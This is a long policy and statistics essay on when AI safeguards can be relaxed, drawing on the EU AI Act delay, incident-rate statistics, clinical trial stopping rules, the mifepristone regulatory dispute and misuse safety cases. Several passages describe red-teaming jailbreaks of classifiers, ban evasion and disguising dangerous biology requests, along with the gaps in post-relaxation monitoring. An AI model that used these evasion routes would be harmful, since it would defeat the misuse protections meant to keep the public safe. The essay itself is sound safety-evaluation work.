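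The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that the duties begin a set time after the Commission decided that enough support was available, in the form of standards, other technical specifications or its own guidelines. The duties would begin no later than a backstop date, even without that decision.

| | Original start | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law adopted in July 2026 |
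|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission's decision, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | 2 August 2028 |

The Parliament and the Council deleted the test and kept the backstop dates. In their joint report, the Parliament's two lead committees gave "legal certainty and predictability" as the reason. Governments made similar arguments in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark also wanted definitive deadlines, but asked for the relevant guidance at least six months beforehand.

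Businesses disagreed about the test, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the duties to wait for standards and official guidance. Small firms have good reason to fear duties that start before these are ready, since a large company can afford lawyers and engineers to work out what a vague duty requires. Consumer and civil liberties groups objected to the delay itself.

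Fixed dates remove the public's chance of an earlier start. Under the Commission's proposal, a decision in January 2027 would have brought in the duties for listed uses that July. Under the final law, they begin in December 2027 however soon the standards are ready. Because the fixed dates are the same as the proposal's backstops, the final law can never start the duties earlier than the proposal would have, and it will start them later if the support is ready early enough.

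A fixed date also doesn't remove the problem that led to the delay. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a paper from a technology industry association, warned of a "compliance cliff" if duties started before standards and guidance existed. That could still happen in December 2027. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in due time, but the duties begin whether or not it is. The Commission does have a deadline of 1 August 2027 for explaining how the duties fit with existing product rules, a year before they apply to AI in products.

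Legislators can also move a fixed date. The original date stood in law for two years, and companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. Until late in the process, companies could not be certain which date would apply. If the standards are late again, companies may reasonably expect another postponement, and some will put off their preparations.

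Some effects of the delay will be permanent. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the duties start can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly, and sellers can supply more units of the same model on the same terms. For listed uses, the delay gave companies 16 more months to bring systems to market under this exemption. Setting a date for relaxing an AI safeguard could also have lasting effects, because customers who build products on the looser model will resist any attempt to tighten it again.

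The argument for predictability also applies to relaxing a safeguard, but a backstop would then guarantee that protection ends, even if nobody had found this to be safe. In the Commission's proposal, the backstop guaranteed that protection would eventually start, even if the standards never appeared. A legislature that worries mainly about harm to the public could therefore want a backstop for introducing a safeguard and reject one for relaxing it.

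The incentives differ too. AI companies help to write the harmonised standards, so a rule that made their duties wait for those standards would have given them a reason to work slowly. A backstop would have limited what they gained from delay. By contrast, a company that wants to relax a safeguard already has a reason to produce the evidence quickly. A backstop is more useful when testing falls to someone with little to gain from finishing it, such as an overstretched regulator. Even then, compulsory assessment dates like those for a REMS can prompt the work without ending any protection.

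### Whether a backstop makes the test a formality

The main objection to a combined rule is that people will wait for the backstop and ignore the test. Suppose a company would gain v a month from relaxing a safeguard, the test costs K, the company has a probability q of passing, and it would get the result m months before the backstop. Testing pays only if qvm is greater than K. With a gain of $1 million a month, a test that costs $4 million and an even chance of passing, the company makes more money by waiting for the backstop if the result would come less than eight months before it.

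A later backstop restores the incentive but keeps some needless safeguards in place for longer. It also doesn't fix a second weakness. The backstop takes effect only when nobody has made the finding, and those cases will include a disproportionate number of safeguards that people still need.

Suppose half of all safeguards under review are still needed. Before the backstop, 80% of the unneeded safeguards pass the test, and 10% of the needed ones pass by mistake. For every 100 safeguards, 40 unneeded and five needed ones are therefore removed early. The backstop then removes the remaining 55, of which 45, or 82%, are still needed. Even if the loss from relaxing too early is only four times the loss from needless delay, under the earlier formula a safeguard should stay unless the probability that it is needed falls below 20%. The backstop would remove safeguards at about four times that probability.

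This assumes that somebody tested all 100. If nobody had tested any of them, reaching the backstop would provide no evidence, and the probability would still be 50%. Supporters of combined rules can therefore reply that a backstop should apply only to models that haven't been tested. The rule would still have to put someone other than the company in charge of testing, because a company that expected its model to fail would otherwise avoid the test and wait for the backstop.

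Another reply is that the backstop date could trigger a smaller change. The company might loosen a classifier on that date only for a small group of vetted users, who would then provide some of the missing evidence. Or a company could lose a temporary permission if it hasn't produced evidence to support it by that date, as with medicines. The Translarna case suggests that regulators should also limit how long a permission can continue while they decide.

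A re-tightening trigger makes a backstop less dangerous when the company can detect harm early and reverse the change, as it can with a classifier on its own servers. The trigger helps little if the first sign of trouble would be a biological attack, or if relaxing the safeguard means publishing a model's weights. For those safeguards, an earliest date and a test with no backstop is the better combination, even though some of them will then last longer than they should.

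## How much incident-free use is enough

A test with no backstop date is useful only if someone can pass it in a reasonable time. The simplest evidence a company can offer is a long run of use without a serious incident. Its required length depends mainly on how rare such incidents must be.

### The rule of three

Suppose each session with a model has the same small chance, p, of leading to a serious incident, and that sessions don't affect one another. The chance of n sessions without an incident is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). If p is 3/n or higher, that chance is at most 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the incident rate after n sessions without an incident, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

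If a regulator will tolerate one serious incident per 10 million sessions, the company needs 30 million sessions without one. A service with 10 million sessions a month would reach that in three months, perhaps before a new model replaced the old one, while a service with 100,000 a month would need 25 years.

The 95% confidence level is a choice, and some industries accept less. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock, notes that car makers sometimes accept 50% for vehicle components. For confidence C, the 3 in the formula becomes −ln(1 − C), so 50% confidence would take 7 million clean sessions, 99% would take 46 million and 99.9% would take 69 million. Someone who thinks that relaxing a safeguard too early would do 999 times as much damage as a needless delay should want a number closer to 69 million.

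A good model can also fail the test. If its true rate is one incident per 100 million sessions, a tenth of the regulator's limit, it has a 26% chance of at least one incident in 30 million sessions.

Real sessions aren't independent, either. Someone who discovers a jailbreak may use it a thousand times and then post it online, so incidents tend to come in bursts. Also, only a few hundred of thirty million sessions might come from people trying to do serious harm. The record would then be much weaker evidence about the safeguard than you would expect from the total.

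### One incident, and incidents nobody reports

A single incident raises the upper bound on the rate, though it doesn't prove that the rate is too high. The 95% bound becomes m/n, where n is the number of sessions and m, about 4.7, solves e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05. With one incident in 30 million sessions, the company can claim only that the rate is below one in 6.3 million. To get back to one in 10 million, it needs about 47 million sessions in all, with no further incidents.

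Unreported incidents have a similar effect. If the company hears of only half of them, it is measuring half the true rate, so it must double the bound. The table shows how many sessions are needed to support a rate of one in 10 million and, in brackets, how long a service with 10 million sessions a month would take to reach that number.

| Incidents the company knows of | If it hears of every incident | If it hears of half |
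|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million (3 months) | 60 million (6 months) |
| 1 | 47 million (4.7 months) | 95 million (9.5 months) |
| 2 | 63 million (6.3 months) | 126 million (12.6 months) |

It is reasonable to assume that a company misses half of its incidents. Even road crashes, which leave a damaged car behind, are reported only about half the time. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States and an estimated true figure of 382. An AI company may hear of a much smaller share of its incidents, and it usually won't know what that share is. If it hears of one in ten, it needs 300 million sessions without a reported incident, which would take two and a half years.

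Incidents also take time to discover. If investigators typically need two months to connect a break-in to a model, the company can learn very little from the latest two months of sessions with no known incidents. A three-month test therefore takes five months, because the company has to wait two more months for incidents from the test period to be discovered.

### Harms too rare to count

Driverless cars show how much incident-free use it can take to demonstrate safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the driverless cars' death rate to within 20% would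 take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure silly. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years, and the 275 million miles in a little over five months. But those would be customers' cars on public roads, so the public would bear the risk while the evidence was being gathered. If the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would die over the 275 million miles.

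Popular AI models already have use on this scale, so counting can work for moderately rare incidents. It doesn't help with catastrophes, because the limit on acceptable risk applies to the whole service. Suppose people would accept one catastrophe in 1,000 years from a model with 10 million sessions a month. That is one in 120 billion sessions, and the rule of three requires 360 billion sessions without a catastrophe, which would take 3,000 years. Doubling the traffic wouldn't shorten the wait, because sessions would accumulate twice as fast but each could carry only half the risk.

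*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how long aircraft software would have to run without failing to show that it is reliable enough. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If an observer starts with no view about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine, before there was an even chance of another billion.

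Better statistics can't make up for the shortage of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini add that an observer who tests a system for only 1,000 hours without failure, and then claims it has an even chance of running for a million, must have more or less believed that before the test.

A developer's past successes are weak evidence that its next model will be safe. If a method has worked all n times it was tried, an observer who started with no view should put the chance that it works next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that has released ten models without a catastrophe, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next one is not safe enough. Even this estimate assumes that the next model is similar to the others.

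Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less as testing continues. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the expected time to the next failure was about 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures, and 1/70 after 130. Testers had found the common faults early, and the rare ones took longer to appear. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so an AI company that retrains a classifier after a jailbreak can't simply add the new incident-free sessions to the old ones.

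Engineers can avoid relying on a single component. Under British nuclear guidance of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants used separate safety systems to bring the overall risk down. An AI company could likewise combine a classifier with a team that monitors accounts. If each misses one dangerous request in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, together they miss one in a million. But in experiments, software versions written by separate teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A well-disguised request might similarly fool both the classifier and the team.

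### When to look at the data

Even where counting incidents can work, the company has to decide when to check the count. Suppose it plans to relax the safeguard after 30 million sessions if there have been no incidents, after 47 million if there has been one, and after 63 million if there have been two. If the company checked at only one of these totals, a model exactly at the tolerated limit would have a 5% chance of passing. Checking at all three raises that to 9.4%, because the model has more chances to pass by luck.

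Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago, because they didn't want to keep giving patients a placebo once a drug had clearly worked. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a trial that gave 3,837 heart attack patients either the drug propranolol or a placebo. The trial's monitoring board planned to check the number of deaths seven times, requiring stronger evidence to stop at the early checks. At the sixth check, the test statistic for the difference between the groups was 2.82, above the required 2.23, and the board ended the trial almost a year early.

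The standard assumed that equal numbers of deaths would occur between looks, but the board met when its schedule allowed, so Lan and DeMets allocated the allowed error by information time. In a survival trial, information time is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. Twenty deaths advance the trial by the same amount whether they occur over a month or a year.

Their method treats the 5% risk of a false positive as a budget. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares it to five dollars in a bank account, of which researchers might spend one at each of three early looks at the data and two at the end. Lan and DeMets replaced these fixed amounts with a curve that gives the total spent by any point in the trial. Researchers choose the curve in advance but don't have to fix the number or dates of the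 looks. The table compares two common curves.

| Share of expected deaths so far | Error spent, O'Brien–Fleming curve | Error spent, Pocock curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

The first curve makes it very hard to declare success early but barely raises the final standard. In a drug trial with five equally spaced looks at the data, the score the drug needs falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the last, compared with 1.96 in a trial with only one look. Under the second curve, the drug needs 2.41 at every look. An AI company relaxing a safeguard has reason to prefer the first curve, because early users may differ from later ones.

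Researchers could still cheat by adding looks at the data when the results are close to the stopping boundary. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that a determined researcher can double the error rate this way, though the usual curves limit the increase. The flexibility is also valuable when a treatment does harm. Researchers stopped one trial of heart rhythm drugs after less than a tenth of the expected events because the drugs were hurting patients.

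Pfizer's 2020 trial of its Covid vaccine with BioNTech also followed information time. The plan scheduled analyses by the number of Covid cases among participants, with the final one due at 164. The first came at 94 cases in early November. Infections were rising fast in the United States, where most of the trial's sites were, and within about ten days Pfizer had its final result from 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. If infections had been rare that autumn, the trial could have taken months longer. Pfizer also set a slightly higher standard for the final analysis to compensate for the earlier look at the data.

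An AI company hopes to have no incidents, so it can't use them as its clock. It can count sessions, but attempted attacks would be a better measure. The 162 placebo cases showed that participants were meeting the virus, whereas a quiet month for a chatbot may mean only that nobody attacked it. (Nor does a clean record with the safeguard on show what would happen with it off.)

Some evidence still takes time to gather. At the main analysis of its Covid-19 vaccine trial, Pfizer had a median of two months of safety data, and it planned to follow participants for two years. The propranolol trial ended without showing whether patients should take the drug for five years. A rule for relaxing AI safeguards could therefore require both a number of attempted attacks and a minimum number of months.

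### Tests that allow constant checking

An AI company sees its logs every day and won't want to wait for scheduled checks. With an ordinary test, someone who keeps checking will eventually get a false positive. Anytime-valid tests keep the false positive rate at 5% however often someone checks and whenever they stop.

The idea can be explained as a series of bets. A sceptic believes that the model causes at least one serious incident per 10 million sessions, and the company bets against this, starting with $1. The odds are set so that the company can't expect to make money if the sceptic is right. In that case, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. If it does reach $20, it can reject the sceptic's belief with the usual 95% confidence.

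Suppose the company bets that the true rate is one in 100 million. Its money then multiplies by about 2.5 with every 10 million clean sessions and falls to a tenth after each incident. With no incidents, the company reaches $20 after 33 million sessions, so being able to check at any moment requires only about 11% more sessions than the rule of three. With one incident, it needs 59 million sessions instead of 47 million. The company could also bet that the rate is zero. It would then reach $20 after 30 million clean sessions, as under the rule of three, but the first incident would permanently reduce its money to zero.

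*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies such tests to audits in which the auditor picks each case based on earlier results, often with only 10 to 50 cases in total. The method tests two claims at once, first that the system performs well enough on every sizeable group of inputs, and second that the auditor's search will eventually find a group where it doesn't. Rejecting the first means the system fails the audit, and rejecting the second means it passes.

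They tried the method on an AI system that pulls details such as housing and drug use from patients' medical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% they required, but its agreement on particular topics ranged from 58% to 100%. An automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak topics, which an average would have hidden. In a separate experiment with planted weaknesses, an auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases.

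These audits can fail a system quickly, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably pass one until the auditor has used all the cases allotted in advance. A pass means little if the auditor is weak, and in their experiments less capable auditors often passed flawed systems. The weaknesses in these experiments affected at least 5% of inputs, so the results don't show that 20 cases could rule out a jailbreak that works once in a million sessions.

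### Building on cautious early use

Companies usually start with some view of a system, and strong prior evidence can reduce the amount of incident-free use they need. But even a small chance that this evidence is wrong can account for most of the risk. In an example from Strigini (2025), there is a 90% chance that the risk per use is one in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The overall risk per use is then about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the analysis was wrong.

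Early use is likely to expose an error that large. 1,000 uses without an incident would almost rule out a risk of one in 100 and lower the overall risk estimate to about one in 7 million. But if the bad possibility were a risk of one in 100,000, the same 1,000 uses would barely make it less likely.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a method for expanding use in steps. The method requires only one prior judgement, the probability that the system has no fault that could ever cause the accident in question. For everything else, it assumes the worst possibility consistent with a clean record. It then calculates how much further use the record supports, which the paper calls the confidence horizon. The requirements for 95% confidence that this further use will be accident-free are as follows.

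| Further use, compared with clean use so far | Prior probability of no such fault |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 50% |
| The same amount | 82% |
| Five times as much | 92% |
| 100 times as much | 95% |

Suppose 1,000 vetted biologists use a model with looser safeguards for two months without an incident. If the company was 82% sure at the start that the looser safeguards were safe, it can let the same group continue for two more months or admit 2,000 people for one month. If it was 92% sure, it can admit 5,000 people for two months. At 92%, a year without an incident justifies about 17 more months if use grows steadily, compared with five years if use stays constant. To justify 100 times as much use as it has observed, the company must have been about as confident at the start as it wants to be at the end.

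A single accident voids the calculation. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong sign that something is wrong. The method also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that counts safe use from before a change, if there is good reason to think the change was an improvement. AI companies update their models often, so they would need an extension like this.

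Justifying the 82% or 92% is harder. Bishop and colleagues consider such figures plausible for a simple emergency brake in a controlled setting, but generally not for complex systems that depend on machine learning. They suggest starting instead from confidence that the risk is below some very low level, and the company would have to keep increasing that confidence with other tests. People have found jailbreaks so often that no company could be 92% sure its classifier can't be bypassed. A company might reasonably be that sure about a narrow relaxation, such as letting Fable 5 explain a blood test.

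### What would settle it for a particular harm

For a harm that appears quickly and that society can survive occasionally, such as a break-in at a small business, counting incidents can settle within months whether to relax a safeguard. The AI company should decide beforehand what counts as a serious incident, what rate is tolerable and when it will review the count, and estimate what share of incidents it will hear about. Otherwise it could keep its record clean by deciding afterwards that an awkward case was not serious. DeMets and Lan likewise insist that a clinical trial state its main question in advance.

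With a rarer harm, testers can attempt the attack themselves instead of waiting for criminals to do it. If one session in a million is a serious attempt, a rate of one incident in 10 million sessions means one attempt in ten succeeds. By the rule of three, 30 realistic attempts without success would support the same bound as 30 million incident-free ordinary sessions. But if attempts are ten times as common, testers need 300 for the same bound. They also have to be as skilled as the attackers, which is easier to believe if they are independent and rewarded for success. Near misses can add evidence too. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on assessing machine-learning components that affect safety, lists them alongside tests and field data as evidence that can support a safety claim.

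For a catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic, the case for relaxing a safeguard has to come from evidence about what the model can do. A controlled trial might show that the model gives novices no meaningful help, or a comparison might show that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Years without a catastrophe add little to either finding, because even ten of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that such catastrophes happen less often than about once every three years.

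## Whether a record made under safeguards shows what happens without them

An incident count describes a model with its safeguards on, but the decision to relax them depends on what would happen with them off. Suppose a classifier stops 99 of every 100 harmful attempts, and the service still sees one serious harm per 10 million sessions. For one attempt to get through, people must have made about 100, or one per 100,000 sessions. If every attempt would succeed without the classifier, removing it would raise the rate of harm to one per 100,000 sessions. Removal could also attract new attackers, and if attempts tripled, the rate would be about one per 33,000.

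In general, if harm occurs at a rate h while a safeguard stops a share s of attempts, and removing the safeguard multiplies the number of attempts by g, the rate of harm becomes gh/(1 − s). The table starts from the same record of one harm per 10 million sessions.

| Share of attempts the safeguard stops | Harm after removal, same number of attempts | Harm after removal, three times as many attempts |
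|---|---|---|
| None | One per 10 million | One per 3.3 million |
| 90% | One per million | One per 330,000 |
| 99% | One per 100,000 | One per 33,000 |
| 99.9% | One per 10,000 | One per 3,300 |

The incident record can't show which row applies, because a useless safeguard facing few attackers would produce the same number of incidents as an excellent one facing many.

Even a long record made under a safeguard may not show that removing it is safe. By the rule of three, 30 million clean sessions with the safeguard on support an upper limit of one harm per 10 million sessions while it stays on. If the safeguard stops 99% of harms, supporting the same limit with it off would take 100 times as many clean sessions recorded with it on, or 25 years of use at 10 million sessions a month. The company would also need to know that the safeguard stopped 99% of attempts and that removing it wouldn't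 attract more attempts.

### Mifepristone and the missing reports

Relaxing a safeguard can also take away the means of noticing harm. In 2000, the FDA approved the abortion drug mifepristone for use up to seven weeks into pregnancy, with restrictions. In 2016, it extended the limit to ten weeks, cut the required visits from three to one and let health professionals other than doctors prescribe the drug. It also stopped requiring prescribers to report serious complications other than deaths. The agency reasoned that the drug's safety profile was "essentially unchanged" after 15 years of reports.

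The FDA had evidence about the change in visits from patients who had already gone without them. Its review covered more than 30,000 women who took misoprostol, the second drug in the treatment, at home. The FDA (2022) also discussed a Swedish hospital study cited in a petition to restore the visits. Complications after early medical abortions there had risen from 5.4% in 2008–2010 to 8.2% in 2015. But the 2015 rate was almost the same for abortions at home (8.2%) and in hospital (8.0%), so the move to home treatment didn't obviously explain the rise. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the study at least compared outcomes under both arrangements.

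The FDA had less evidence when it dropped a rule that patients must receive mifepristone in person at a clinic, medical office or hospital. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Mifepristone for Medical Termination of Pregnancy*, a court order stopped the agency from enforcing the rule between July 2020 and January 2021, and the agency suspended enforcement in April 2021 because of the pandemic. It found five reports of serious events from the periods without enforcement, including three deaths, and no apparent difference from periods when the rule applied.

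The agency also considered published studies of remote prescribing, which it described as "not inconsistent" with its conclusion but not enough on their own to establish that mailing the drug was safe. According to court papers on the Department of Justice website (2023), the agency also reviewed the manufacturers' one-year assessment report and information from advocacy groups. In December 2021, it announced that it would remove the rule and require pharmacies that supply the drug to be certified. Both changes took effect in January 2023.

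Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion sued, and in August 2023 a federal appeals court held that the FDA had probably acted unlawfully both times (Fifth Circuit, 2023). The judges said that in 2016 the agency ended the reporting duty because it knew the risks under the old rules, but failed to consider that it was about to change those rules or to address the combined effect of the changes. In 2021 it relied on reports after giving up its best source of them, the prescribers. Manufacturers still had to report serious events, but they had no direct contact with patients. The court called it unreasonable for an agency to end a reporting duty and then "use the resulting absence of data to support its decision".

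PhRMA (2024), the drug industry's association, told the Supreme Court that lower-court judges had misunderstood adverse event reporting and that Congress did not require a single study to cover every change. Unikowsky, in *Mifepristone and the rule of law, part IV*, criticises an earlier ruling in the case that faulted the FDA for dropping safeguards on the basis of studies done with those safeguards in place. He points out that the FDA used at least three studies to assess both the ten-week limit and home use of misoprostol, so some of its evidence covered more than one change. ACOG, SMFM and SFP (2025), three medical societies, say that mifepristone's safety record stayed stable after the FDA lifted restrictions they consider medically unnecessary.

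The number of reports seems to have fallen sharply. In 2018 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the FDA had identified about 4,200 adverse events up to June 2017, among 3.2 million users. FDA figures for the whole period to the end of 2024 total 4,252 cases. If the two counts follow the same rules, the agency received at most about a hundred reports in the last seven and a half years of that period, compared with about 250 a year before. Prescribers still had to report deaths, and those reports rose from 20 to 36. The FDA says it cannot attribute the deaths to the drug with certainty, and it found no new safety signals.

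The fall doesn't show that complications became more or less common. Reporting was incomplete even under the old duty, which covered only certain events. A witness for the plaintiffs testified that a single provider had recorded 1,530 adverse events in 2010, when the FDA's database held 664 for the whole country.

On 13 June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the case because the plaintiffs had no legal right to sue, as Howe explains in *Supreme Court preserves access to abortion pill*. It therefore never decided whether the FDA's evidence was good enough. The Fifth Circuit's ruling never took effect.

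The FDA is reviewing the drug again on the orders of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. *FDA just launched a study on the abortion pill* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that when the agency launched its safety study in June 2026, health experts warned that the review could skip over established science. ABC News' *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (2026) reports that the agency expects to finish the study by mid-December and report by March 2027, then decide whether to change the rules. Opponents of abortion condemned the timetable. The study looks for unknown safety problems in a database of injuries and side effects from large health networks and insurers. The database may capture complications that prescribers no longer report.

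Louisiana is suing over mifepristone being supplied by mail. The FDA and the manufacturers have urged the Fifth Circuit not to restore in-person dispensing, arguing that doing so would disrupt the review, according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*. The Supreme Court has blocked any change until the case returns to it.

### Testing a relaxation before making it

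Researchers can sometimes test a safeguard without removing it for anyone. Patients who receive mifepristone must sign a form about its risks. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes a randomised trial in which some patients took a knowledge test after reviewing and signing the form, and others took it before. Every patient still signed the form, but the two groups scored about the same, which showed that the form added little to what they knew.

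An AI company can do something similar by running a new classifier alongside the old one while only the old one blocks requests. Reviewers then read requests that the old classifier blocked and the new one would have allowed. If they read 3,000 at random and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous. That may still be too many, because a company that would allow 8,500 more requests a day could let through as many as eight dangerous ones daily. After the switch, the old classifier can keep flagging requests without blocking them, so the company doesn't lose its records.

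These logs also help reviewers estimate how often people attempt something harmful, which they can't learn from the incident count. But the logs include many harmless requests and leave out attackers who never try because they expect a refusal. A block also ends the exchange, so reviewers can't see what the user would have asked next. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research. A reviewer could therefore mistake the most serious attempts for false alarms.

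A company could also relax the safeguard for a random 1% of users and compare them with everyone else over the same period. Random selection makes the two groups similar, and a new jailbreak or a busy month affects both. On the service with 10 million sessions a month, the relaxed group would have 300,000 sessions in three months. If removing the safeguard raised the rate of harm to one per 100,000 sessions, the company would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident in that time. The trial would therefore detect a large increase in harm quickly, but it would be expected to cause about three serious harms, probably to people who never agreed to take part. To show that harm stayed below one per 10 million sessions, the company would need 30 million relaxed sessions without an incident, a hundred times as many as in the three-month trial.

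Attackers can also distort a trial that weakens a safeguard for a random 1% of accounts. Someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one with the weaker safeguard, so the company should randomly assign groups by verified person rather than by account. If the trial is secret, it won't attract the attackers who would come back if the company announced the change to everyone. It measures what existing users do with a looser model, so it is more informative about accidents than about deliberate attacks.

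Trusted access programmes test looser safeguards on people the company has chosen because they are unlikely to misuse the model. OpenAI began its cybersecurity programme as a pilot, and *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says the company expects to adapt its safeguards to what it learns from early participants. It can learn how much the safeguards had hindered defenders and whether the model does unexpected damage when honest people use it, but very little about attackers. If one member of the public in 10,000 is malicious and vetting excludes 95% of them, a programme with 5,000 users has a 97.5% chance of containing no malicious users. The company would then probably see a clean record even if the model would help every attacker who gained access. Such a record supports admitting more people who have passed the same checks, but not opening the model to the public.

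Tests of what the model can do avoid this problem because they can start with the safeguards off. In an uplift trial, novices attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, some with an unrestricted model and others with ordinary tools. If the model makes no meaningful difference, the safeguard is preventing little, whatever its incident record. If the model makes a large difference, years without an incident may only show that the safeguard works. Fable 5 made a large difference in Anthropic's biology tests, so a record without incidents would be a poor reason to remove its classifier.

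### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards, measures the missing s in the formula above, or something close to it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn red-teaming results into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm.

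Experts first write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Testers then try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many useful answers each tester obtains per hour spent evading the safeguards. Banning testers' accounts would make the results erratic, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures. The result is a curve showing how much time an attacker would lose to the safeguards.

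An "uplift model" estimates risk based on how long safeguards delay attackers. It multiplies the number of attacks people attempt each year by the average chance that one succeeds and by the damage a success would do. The chance of success depends on how long the attacker works. If a novice would need four weeks to get certain answers from an unrestricted assistant, and evading safeguards adds six weeks, the novice has the same chance of success after ten weeks with safeguards as after four weeks without them.

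Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 novices a year each spend ten weeks on an attack. With an unrestricted assistant, each would have a 2% chance of success after ten weeks and a 0.4% chance after four.

| What attackers can use | Chance that one attack succeeds | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| Assistant with safeguards that take six weeks to evade | 0.4% | 0.08 |
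| Unrestricted assistant | 2% | 0.40 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.06 successful attacks a year, or about one every 17 years. Without safeguards it would add 0.38, or more than one every three years. The method estimates both figures, which an incident record does not, so a company could use it to judge whether to relax safeguards before doing so.

The estimate depends heavily on expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think developers can choose cautious versions. One of these assumptions, that the number of attacks a year is fixed, matters particularly for relaxation because weaker safeguards might encourage more people to try. If the number doubled to 40, the unrestricted assistant would add 0.78 successful attacks a year instead of 0.38. To make its testers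 resemble real attackers, the developer in the example hires skilled people, pays them well for success and gives them no shares in the company.

Safeguards can also weaken after release as more people look for ways around them. The developer therefore keeps testing and promises that if it finds the risk heading over the limit, it will bring the risk down within one month, by restricting access if necessary. Clymer and colleagues say the month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer would need. They checked it with a simulation in which a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the limit because novices needed time to make progress.

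This leaves two months to spare, but the developer's month to respond starts only when it discovers the jailbreak. If attackers kept the jailbreak secret for more than two months, the response would come too late. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't prompt more attacks, and it applies only to slow attacks. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such dangers as an open problem.

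The same delay affects the evidence gathered after a deliberate relaxation. If attacks take months to prepare, a company should expect a first month without attacks whether or not the relaxation was a mistake.

### From one model to the next

By the time a company has gathered this evidence, it may be about to replace the model. Estimates of the number of attackers and the time they are willing to spend can carry over if the new model serves the same public, because they depend mainly on people, although a more capable model might attract more attackers. The chance of success with unrestricted help depends on the model, so the company has to measure it again. The time needed to evade the safeguards depends on both the people and the model. An unchanged classifier might be easier to evade if the new model can follow disguised requests that the old one could not.

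Findings about a model's capabilities carry over to either weaker or stronger models, but not both. If an unrestricted model gives attackers no meaningful help, a weaker model of the same kind probably won't either, but a stronger one might. If a model does help attackers, its stronger successor probably will too.

When the FDA approved a generic version of mifepristone in 2019, it relied on a finding that the generic was therapeutically equivalent to the brand-name drug. An AI developer could test for a similar equivalence between an old model and a new one by giving both the same dangerous tasks with safeguards off, then having the same red team attack both with safeguards on. If the new model does no better on the tasks and takes at least as long to jailbreak, the old model's record is reasonable evidence about the new one. Most new models will do better on the tasks, since developers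 build them to be more capable. The developer could then still use the old record to decide what to test, but not to justify skipping the tests.

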